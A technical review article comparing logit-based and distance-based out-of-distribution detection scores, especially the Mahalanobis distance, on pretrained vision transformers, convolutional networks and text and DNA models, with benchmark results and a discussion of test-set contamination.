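# Why Mahalanobis and other distance-based detectors do well on vision transformers and large pretrained models

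## Which scores are being compared, and how is detection measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of a trained classifier's classes. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed set of classes, even when none is correct, and it often does so with high confidence. The usual remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. When the score falls below a threshold, the system can decline to answer or pass the picture to a person.

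Most of the large-scale tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Images that show one of the training classes are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD image is near-OOD if it resembles a training class and far-OOD if it doesn't, as with a black frame from a failed camera. Donuts are near-OOD because ImageNet-1k has a class for bagels but none for donuts. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested the strongest detector in their comparison on photographs of donuts, and it accepted 84% of them as ID, most often classifying them as bagels. It also accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which look much like the ImageNet class of sea lions.

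Most scores are either logit-based or distance-based. Logit-based scores are computed from the classifier's output, the numbers it assigns to its classes. Distance-based scores use the network's internal description of a picture, one step before that output, and measure how far it lies from the descriptions of the training pictures. On ImageNet-scale tests, the best results have come from Mahalanobis-type distances on certain pretrained vision transformers, while the same distances often give little improvement, or worse results, on small convolutional networks trained from scratch.

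### From picture to features to logits

A classifier has two parts. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, an encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers, the features, and a linear head turns the features into $C$ logits, one raw score per class:

$$z = Wh + b$$

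The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

The encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer (ViT), among other types. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. Each layer combines only neighbouring points, so wide context builds up slowly with depth. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. At that patch size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. Self-attention layers can combine information from all the patches, from the first layer onwards. The network also adds an extra vector, the classification token, to the sequence. The token's final state serves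 as the features and has 768 entries in the "Base" size.

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection, and fine-tuning means continuing the training on the task at hand. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on several collections, including ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. They then replaced the head with a new one that had a row for each class of the smaller task, and fine-tuned the network. Without strong regularization, transformers pretrained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets (a standard family of convolutional networks) of similar size. With larger pretraining sets, the transformers matched or overtook the ResNets. People who use vision transformers have therefore tended to use pretrained ones, so comparisons between "transformers" and "convolutional networks"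 often involve a difference in training history as well as architecture.

### Measuring detection

Papers mostly report two numbers. The first is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID test images pass. Suppose a detector scores 100 ID images and 50 OOD images. If the threshold lets through 95 of the ID images and 10 of the OOD images, the FPR is 20%. Lower is better, and a score that ignored the image would have an FPR of about 95%. The threshold depends only on ID images, which matters in practice because nobody knows beforehand what the OOD inputs will be.

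The second number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explained it as the probability that a random positive example, here an ID image, gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three ID images score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD images score 5 and 2. The ID image has the higher score in five of the six possible ID–OOD pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

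AUROC and FPR can rank two scores differently, so a claim that one score is better needs to name the metric. On a Swin transformer (a variant of the ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 88.0% for Mahalanobis distance, slightly better than the 86.3% for the simplest logit-based score. But Mahalanobis distance had a clearly worse FPR, 62.8% compared with 51.1%. FPR is measured at a single point on the ROC curve, which is set by the worst-scoring 5% of ID images. A few ID images with very poor scores can lower the threshold enough to admit many OOD images while hardly changing the AUROC.

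Measuring detection also requires a clean test set. An image counts as OOD only if it shows no training class, even in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many standard test sets fail this requirement. They inspected 400 random images from each and found an ImageNet-1k class in 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. If a good detector accepts a picture of a flying fox because it correctly recognises the oranges in the background, the test counts that as an error. After Species was cleaned, the FPR of Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer fell by 33.2 points and that of the simplest logit-based score by 25.6, so the uncleaned test set had understated the distance's lead. Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes, and its main metric is the FPR averaged over those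 classes.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD data is less clearly defined than either metric. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, follow the common convention. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, are each near-OOD for a network trained on the other, while SVHN, a set of house-number digits, is far-OOD for CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, and sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. They classed SVHN as mid for the CIFAR sets and far for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

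### Scores from logits

All the scores below follow the same convention: higher means more familiar. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c\, p_c$$

A detector needs only to rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to do this even though its value alone is a poor guide. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But with a network trained on CIFAR-10, MSP separated the CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

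MSP has an awkward property when classes resemble each other. A clear photograph of one dog breed may split its probability among three breeds, and the low maximum then looks like unfamiliarity. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax and taking the largest logit, a score they called MaxLogit:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_c\, z_c$$

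This lowered the mean FPR from 41.3% to 35.8% on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes hardly overlap, the AUROCs of the two scores were within 0.14 points of each other.

The Energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits at once. With the temperature parameter set to one, it is

$$S_{\text{Energy}} = \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c}$$

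(The energy itself is the negative of this.) When one logit is much larger than the others, it dominates the sum, so Energy and MaxLogit are nearly equal. The log of MSP is exactly the difference between these two scores, $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{Energy}}$. Both tend to be high for familiar images, so part of the signal cancels in MSP.

Softmax discards any constant shift in the logits. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) differ by a shift of 6, so they give identical probabilities and an MSP of 99.95% each, while MaxLogit gives 10 for the first and 4 for the second. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. On a CIFAR-10 network, Energy cut the average FPR from 51.0% to 33.0%, though the average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to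 91.9%.

### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance (MD) as an OOD score for trained classifiers. One first runs all $N$ training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class. Then one subtracts from every feature vector its own class's mean and computes a single covariance matrix from what is left:

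$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^{\top}$$

This is the shared covariance, a description of how features scatter around their class mean, averaged over classes. For a new image one computes the distance to each class and keeps the smallest:

$$\mathrm{MD}_c = (h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{MD}} = -\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c$$

This is technically the squared distance, but squaring does not change the ranking. The method has nothing to tune and does not require retraining the network.

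The inverse covariance does the work. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the distance as a sum over the principal directions of $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{MD}_c = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{y_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $y_d$ is how far the image lies from the class mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the within-class variance along that direction. The covariance spectrum is the list of the $\lambda_d$ in descending order. A deviation of a given size counts for more along directions where the training features vary less.

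A class might have two-dimensional features with a standard deviation of 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second. One test image is at (10, 0) relative to the class mean and another is at (0, 5). In Euclidean distance, the first is twice as far from the mean, 10 against 5. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 10²/10² = 1, because it is one standard deviation out, where many training images are. The second is five standard deviations out, in a direction in which the class varies little, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 5²/1² = 25, which makes it the farther of the two.

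A separate covariance matrix for each class would describe the classes better, but each class has too few images to estimate one reliably. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 training images per class, while the covariance matrix of 768 features has about 295,000 distinct entries. With 2,048 features, as in a ResNet-50, a matrix estimated from 1,300 images would not have an inverse. Pooling the classes to estimate a single matrix solves this, but assumes that they all have the same covariance.

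The 2018 method had two further parts that have mostly dropped out of use. Lee and colleagues changed each test image slightly to raise its score, and they combined distances from several layers of the network using weights learned on validation data. Both additions mattered a great deal. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, MSP had an FPR of 67.5%, plain MD on the final features 45.5%, and MD with both additions 3.6%. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that the field has since moved to the final features alone. MD here means this plain score, whereas the famous early results came from the method with both additions.

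Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) comes from Ren and colleagues. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features together and without labels, and subtract the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}} = -\min_c \left(\mathrm{MD}_c - \mathrm{MD}_0\right)$$

Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the image fits the best class than it fits a general model of training images. The subtraction removes distance unrelated to class, which can otherwise be large enough to hide the useful part.

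The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) drops the Gaussians. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every feature vector by its length, the feature norm, store the results for the training set, and measure the distance from the test image to its $k$-th closest training example:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - u_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

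where $u_{(k)}$ is the length-normalized feature vector of that neighbour. They chose $k$ = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Between vectors of length one, the Euclidean distance depends only on the angle, so KNN compares directions and ignores norms. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It also has no covariance, so it would not reverse a ranking in the way that MD does in the two-point example.

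KNN and plain MD therefore differ in both length normalization and the rescaling of directions. Müller and Hein separate the two with Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its norm and then computes class means, covariance and distance as in plain MD.

### What the logits leave out

Lee and colleagues did not pick the Mahalanobis distance arbitrarily. They derived it from the softmax classifier, and the derivation also shows where the two families part. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a fraction $\pi_c$ of the data. The log of the joint probability of features $h$ and class $c$, leaving out a constant, is

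$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \log \pi_c$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

The first term is quadratic in $h$ and does not depend on $c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the features is that class's joint probability divided by the sum over all classes, so the quadratic term contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator and cancels. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, with weights $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and bias $b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$, which is exactly a linear head followed by a softmax. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would differ and would not cancel.

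The missing term, which MD keeps and softmax probabilities discard, doesn't affect which class is chosen. But it may be the most important term for judging whether the image resembles any class at all, because it grows as the features move far out in any direction.

Suppose the two-point example has a second class, equally common and with the same spread, whose mean is offset from the first by (40, 0). For the image at (10, 0), the squared distances to the two classes are 1 and 9, and the softmax gives the first class 98.2%. For the image at (0, 5), they are 25 and 41, and the softmax gives the first class 99.97%. The second image therefore looks more familiar under MSP, although it lies five standard deviations from both class means along the second direction. Moving it to (0, 500) would not change its MSP, MaxLogit or Energy score, because the classes have the same mean along the second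 direction and the head puts no weight there.

Energy deserves a closer look, because Liu and colleagues recommend it as a score aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Under the Gaussian model one can check how well aligned it is. Summing the joint probabilities over classes gives, again leaving out a constant,

$$\log p(h) = S_{\text{Energy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$$

Energy thus differs from the log density by exactly the term that the softmax cancels. RMD falls between the families. Along directions in which the class means do not differ, $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ agree, so RMD's subtraction removes the quadratic term, as the softmax does. Along directions that separate the classes, part of that term remains.

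Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but a network with a softmax head can have features that are distributed very differently, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As some support, they found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the class means are well placed, but it is little evidence about the tails, which matter for detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible, and whether real features fit the model varies from network to network.

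The loss of information does not depend on Gaussians, though. *ViM* (2022) splits a trained network's features into a part in the span of the head's weight vectors and a part orthogonal to them, which becomes zero when multiplied by $W$. A score that uses the angle between the features and this orthogonal part, but no logits, detected OOD photographs of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the logit-based scores in the same comparison.

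How much information the classification head discards depends on its size. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and 10 logits, so at least 502 directions in feature space do not affect the logits. A ViT-Base for ImageNet-1k has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so the features can be fully recovered from the logits unless the head's weight matrix is rank-deficient. In that case, information is lost only when a score reduces the thousand logits to one number. Discarded directions don't seem to fully explain the advantage of distance-based detectors, because distances should then add the most on small networks with few classes, and the reported pattern is closer to the opposite. The information missing from the logits makes an advantage for MD possible, but whether MD has one depends on how the features are arranged.

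Late in training, when a network no longer makes errors on its training images, the features of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means spread out until they have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse after measuring it in three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets. In the limit, the head picks the nearest class mean by Euclidean distance, and the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, which MD has to invert, goes to zero. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that collapse often appears on the training images but not on test images. In that case, $\Sigma$ describes a tighter cluster than new ID images form, and MD can place those images many standard deviations from their class mean.

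## How large is the advantage on pretrained vision transformers?

On the vision transformers that suit it best, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) wrongly accepts about half as many unfamiliar images as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On some other transformers with the same pretraining data, it wrongly accepts more than MSP does. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on which networks a study includes, and also on its test images. For several years, many of the images used to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection were not OOD.

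### Cleaning up the test images

ImageNet-scale tests usually use published, pretrained networks, so one study can cover dozens of them without retraining any. The ID test images are ImageNet-1k's validation images, and the OOD images come from separate collections. Suitable OOD images are hard to find because ImageNet-1k's thousand classes cover a good part of what people photograph.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination in over half of the sampled images from Places and Species. It has two sources. Sometimes a whole class of the OOD set falls inside an ImageNet class. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet-1k has a class for hay. In other cases the OOD label doesn't overlap with ImageNet, but the image also shows an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra in a collection of striped textures. Sets drawn from ImageNet-21k are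 prone to the first problem because some ImageNet-21k classes contain or coincide with ImageNet-1k classes.

Besides penalising detectors that recognise such objects, contamination can reward detectors that miss them. In the photograph of the flying fox, a ResNet-50 missed the oranges and predicted squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image, which the test counted as correct. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained an ImageNet object. Contamination also limits how low the FPR can go. If 57% of a set is really ID, a detector that rejects every true OOD image and accepts the usual 95% of ID images will still have an FPR of about 54%.

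The problem still affects OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark that combines NINCO with four older sets. In samples of 400 images, Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of a set of plants from iNaturalist. Averages over the five sets therefore call for some caution, and NINCO is the safest single set to rely on.

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues first compared each candidate class with dictionary definitions and biological taxonomies. They excluded Sumatran orangutans, for instance, because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though that class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They then looked at every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions on screen to remind them what to look for, and dropped the doubtful cases.

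The ranking of methods depended on the test set. ViM, which combines features with logits, ranked first for one ViT on the older sets. On NINCO, MD ranked first for the same model, and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) rose from sixth to second. NINCO's classes were chosen to be difficult and varied, not sampled at random from unfamiliar images, so an FPR on NINCO is good for comparing detectors but does not predict the error rate in any particular application.

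### Results on 44 networks

In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported the first striking result for MD on a pretrained ViT, using the small CIFAR photographs. Müller and Hein later tested 44 published ImageNet-1k classifiers, including both convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives some of their FPRs on NINCO, in percent. MD and RMD use the features as the network produces them, while the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) always scales them to unit length.

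| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | KNN | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT, large | 47.0 | 37.7 | 68.6 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Augreg ViT, base | 56.8 | 45.4 | 67.7 | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Original ViT, base | 52.2 | 41.0 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| EVA-02, large | 29.0 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| DeiT3, base | 61.0 | 55.2 | 52.6 | 52.5 | 47.4 |
| CLIP ViT, base | 49.7 | 44.0 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
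| SwinV2, base | 48.2 | 38.6 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 48.2 |
| Augreg2 ViT, base | 62.1 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| Mean of all 44 networks | 58.9 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 53.8 | 49.2 |

All eight networks were pretrained on a larger dataset than ImageNet-1k. The augreg ViTs come from a 2022 study by Steiner and colleagues that searched for good combinations of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and regularization. DeiT3 is another training recipe for plain ViTs. EVA-02 was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and the CLIP ViT is a fine-tuned CLIP model. SwinV2 is a newer version of the Swin transformer.

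MD does well on the augreg ViTs. Müller and Hein tested four sizes pretrained on ImageNet-21k, from tiny to large, and on each of them MD had an FPR 10 to 14 points lower than MaxLogit. MaxLogit in turn had a lower FPR than MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same ranking by AUROC on a base augreg ViT, with 94.0% for MD, 90.6% for MaxLogit and 85.5% for MSP. MD also improved on MSP for both easy and hard NINCO classes, whereas MaxLogit improved mostly on the easy ones.

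KNN does badly on these same networks. On the base augreg ViT, it accepted 67.7% of the OOD images, 11 points more than MSP and more than twice as many as MD. KNN and MD both measure how far an image lies from the training features, so distance-based scores don't all work well on this network. Length normalization isn't the main reason KNN fails, because MD on length-normalized features still accepted only 35.7% of the OOD images. The remaining possible explanations are that MD uses the covariance and that it compares images with class means instead of individual neighbours.

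MD also fails on some models. On the base SwinV2, it had an FPR of 58.2%, ten points worse than MSP and almost twenty worse than MaxLogit. The large SwinV2 gave nearly the same result. Weak classification doesn't explain this, since the base SwinV2 is more accurate on ImageNet-1k than the base augreg ViT, 87.1% against 84.5%. MD also did worse than MSP on the base CLIP model. The hardest result to explain is that of the ViT labelled augreg2, which has the same architecture and pretraining data as the base augreg ViT and a slightly higher accuracy. Its FPR with MD was 69.8%, more than double that of the base augreg ViT.

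MD had a lower FPR than MaxLogit on nine of the 15 transformers labelled as pretrained on ImageNet-21k in Müller and Hein's table. Averaged over all 15, the FPR is practically the same, at 46.0% for MD and 46.3% for MaxLogit. Without the four augreg ViTs, MD averages 48.0% and MaxLogit 43.9%. In this sample, plain MD therefore has no advantage over the best simple logit-based score on pretrained transformers as a group, and the impression that it does comes mostly from the augreg ViTs.

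Much of the excitement about MD also comes from comparing it with MSP, which is easy to improve on. MSP averages 54.4% over the same 15 transformers. MD beats it by about eight points, but so does MaxLogit, which needs no training features.

RMD was more consistent than MD. It was slightly worse than MD on the augreg ViTs, but it had a lower FPR than MaxLogit on 12 of the 15 transformers, and its FPR averaged 43.8%. It was also the best of the five scores over all 44 networks. On the base SwinV2, it was ten points better than MD but only level with MSP.

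Even on its best network, plain MD did worse than a softmax-based score. Its lowest FPR was 22.2%, on the large EVA-02, where GEN, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are, had an FPR of 20.3%. Only Mahalanobis scores on length-normalized features had an FPR below 20.3% anywhere in the table.

These comparisons are all on NINCO, which is a hard test, and distances look better on easier ones. The base SwinV2 shows this well:

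| OOD set | MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 52.6 | 81.4 |
| NINCO | 38.6 | 58.2 |
| Textures | 47.7 | 41.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| iNaturalist plants | 13.0 | 3.5 |

MD was far worse on the two sets that most resemble ImageNet's own classes and better on the other three. SSB-hard is badly contaminated, so its figures are the least trustworthy, but MD was also worse on NINCO, which doesn't have that problem. Averaged over all 44 networks, MD led MaxLogit by 1.4 points on NINCO but by 6.5 points (42.5% against 49.0%) on the mean of the five sets. A five-set average alone will therefore make MD look stronger than it is on near-OOD images.

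### A second measurement

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 21 transformers, most of them pretrained on large collections, and its results favour distances much more strongly. On NINCO, the average FPRs were 55.8% for MSP, 63.5% for MaxLogit, 49.3% for KNN, 46.5% for MD and 42.8% for RMD. MD had a lower FPR than MaxLogit on 17 of the 21 models, and none of the four exceptions was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. For 12 selected classifiers that were fine-tuned or fully trained on ImageNet-1k, the average FPRs over the five OpenOOD sets were about 53% for both MSP and MaxLogit, 40.1% for KNN, and 37.2% for both MD and RMD.

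Part of the difference from Müller and Hein comes from the choice of networks. Janiak and colleagues did not include SwinV2 or augreg2, on which MD does badly, or any convolutional networks. But the two studies also disagree about networks that they share. The table compares their FPRs on NINCO:

| Network | MaxLogit, Müller and Hein | MD, Müller and Hein | MaxLogit, Janiak and colleagues | MD, Janiak and colleagues |
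|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT, base | 45.4 | 31.3 | 49.3 | 40.5 |
| Augreg ViT, large | 37.7 | 24.2 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| CLIP ViT, base | 44.0 | 57.2 | 68.5 | 37.9 |
| CLIP ViT, large | 29.9 | 35.3 | 59.1 | 32.0 |

On the large augreg ViT, MD's lead over MaxLogit shrinks from 13.5 points to 1.8. On the base CLIP model, MD goes from 13 points behind MaxLogit to 31 points ahead. NINCO has thousands of images, so chance cannot explain changes this large, and the two procedures must differ in some way.

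For the base augreg ViT, Müller and Hein report 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5%. The later study's accuracies are also one to two points lower for the other three networks in the table. A mismatch in how the images were resized, cropped or colour-scaled could cause these lower accuracies. It would also change the features and logits, so it may help explain why the detection results differ. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason to give more weight to Müller and Hein's figures where the two studies conflict. Their figures also agree closely with earlier ones from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who measured 31.9% for MD and 46.5% for MaxLogit on a base augreg ViT, although Müller and Hein co-authored that study, which weakens the support it provides.

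KNN's ranking also varies between studies. Müller and Hein found it the worst of the five scores on average, while Janiak and colleagues found it better than both MSP and MaxLogit. On the base augreg ViT, its FPR was 67.7% in one study and 54.6% in the other, but it did worse than MaxLogit in both.

Despite these disagreements, both studies support part of the general claim. In both, MD had a lower FPR than MSP and MaxLogit on the augreg ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining, at all three sizes that both tested, and RMD had the lowest average FPR on NINCO of the five scores. The claim that plain MD does well on pretrained transformers in general does not hold, at least for near-OOD images, and neither does any claim about distance-based scores as a single family.

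There is better support for a looser claim, that the features contain useful information that simple logit-based scores miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven scores, and for all but one of the ImageNet-1k classifiers, the best score used the features directly. The best score was often not a pure distance. For SwinV2, it was ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values and then computes Energy from the resulting logits.

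### What the best detector still accepts

The FPR averages around 30% but varies enormously between classes. The best detector in the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues was a base ViT with MD, the one that let through nearly all the Galápagos fur seals and most of the donuts. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders (mostly as barn spiders), 73% of chicken quesadillas (as burritos) and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara). A pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, rarely did better on the classes where the ViT had trouble.

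Most people would find the fur seals hard to identify, but the photographs contain enough information to do it. A ViT classifier for ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of these photographs correctly and 6% as sea lions. The detector fails because its reference points are the ImageNet-1k classes, and a fur seal's features fall well within the normal scatter of sea lion features. Its failures on donuts and quesadillas are more serious, since few people would confuse them with bagels and burritos.

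### Text and DNA

Pretrained transformers are also standard for text, so text results can help show whether the pattern is specific to images. The most common test is CLINC150, which contains dialogue-system requests with 150 known intents and requests that match none of them. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text transformer, and measured AUROCs of 97.92% for MD and 96.99% for MSP. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports 98.4% for MD and 97.1% for MSP with RoBERTa, a similar model with more varied pretraining data. A one-point gain this close to 100% makes a practical difference, as the FPR fell from 12.5% to 7.3%.

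Podolskiy and colleagues found that MD also helped RoBERTa on two other collections of requests. It lowered the FPR from 1.8% to 1.0% on ROSTD and from 18.2% to 11.2% on SNIPS, which has only seven intents, although the SNIPS results varied by about ten points between runs. With a small convolutional network built on fixed word vectors, MD raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 95.2% on CLINC150 and from 95.2% to 98.1% on ROSTD, but lowered it from 93.7% to 87.1% on SNIPS. MD can therefore help with text without a pretrained transformer, but it helped more consistently with one.

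The remaining errors resemble those on NINCO. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read one. Text collections have labelling errors too. One request for a weather forecast is labelled OOD, although weather is among the known intents.

Results on DNA sequences show most clearly that MD can do poorly even on a pretrained transformer. Ren and colleagues took a BERT model pretrained on genomic data and fine-tuned it to classify sequences. MD had an AUROC of 55.87%, barely better than guessing, against 72.02% for MSP and 72.04% for RMD. Early in fine-tuning, MD had reached 77.49%, higher than the final score of either other method, but it fell as the classifier improved. Knowing when to stop would have required OOD examples to test on.

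Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on CLINC150, where it raised MD's AUROC by 22 points from 75.48% with BERT's original features. RMD already had 91.98% with those features. In contrast, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Uppaal and colleagues in which models without fine-tuning detected OOD text better than fine-tuned ones, provided that the OOD text came from a very different source. CLINC150's OOD requests are much closer to the known intents.

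Distance-based scores have a broadly similar advantage on larger language models, though MD does not always. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that distance-based scores outperformed logit-based ones and worked well with as few as ten examples per class. With a single example per class, MD failed because the class mean is then the example itself, so the within-class covariance is zero and has no inverse. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors, still worked with one example and was among the best scores overall. KNN also compares directions, but it was the worst choice on the augreg ViTs.

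Models that generate text have no classes, so MD needs a different form. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on BBC news articles, on text from four other sources. For each article, they averaged the feature vectors of its tokens (words or parts of words) and measured the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the training averages. They compared this with perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated summary is under the model, and with the entropy of the model's predictions. Using features from the generated summaries, the mean FPR was 41.5% for MD and 39.0% for KNN, compared with 63.2% for perplexity and 56.3% for entropy. PEGASUS is far smaller than current language models, so these results may not carry over to them.

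The exception was again the near-OOD set, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. There MD accepted 89.5% of the OOD texts, more than entropy (79.3%) or perplexity (77.8%). Hofmann and colleagues suspected that averaging was the problem, because two texts can contain very different tokens and still have the same mean. They replaced it with a learned weighting of the tokens, in a score that includes MD as a special case. With features from the input articles, this cut the FPR on the CNN and Daily Mail texts from 92.2% to 12.9%. The features therefore did distinguish the two kinds of news, but averaging had hidden most of the difference.

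## How do distance scores do on convolutional networks trained from scratch?

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from its own training set. On convolutional networks trained this way, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) is usually worse at detecting near-OOD images than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The gap is smaller on far-OOD images and sometimes reverses. MD's performance also depends heavily on training details. It can be the best available score on one ResNet-50 and little better than guessing on another trained on the same images.

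### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs on small networks

Ren and colleagues found the lag on three near-OOD tasks. For the CIFAR photographs, they trained a Wide ResNet, which has more filters in each layer than a standard ResNet. For DNA, they trained a small convolutional network on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on sequences from 60 other classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

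| Training data | OOD data | MSP | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.14 | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.27 | 88.49 | 89.71 |
| DNA, 10 classes | DNA, 60 other classes | 66.53 | 53.10 | 68.98 |

MD trailed MSP by 5 points on the first task, by less than a point on the second and by 13 on the third. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) beat MSP on all three, though only slightly on the photographs. RMD uses the same features, class means and shared covariance as MD, so the features contained information that MD did not use.

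Ren and colleagues also replaced the Gaussians with a simple normalizing flow, a density model that can fit more irregular distributions. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 76.10%, still four points behind MSP. Subtracting a second flow, as RMD does with its second Gaussian, raised it to 78.34%, a larger gain than the switch to a more flexible model gave.

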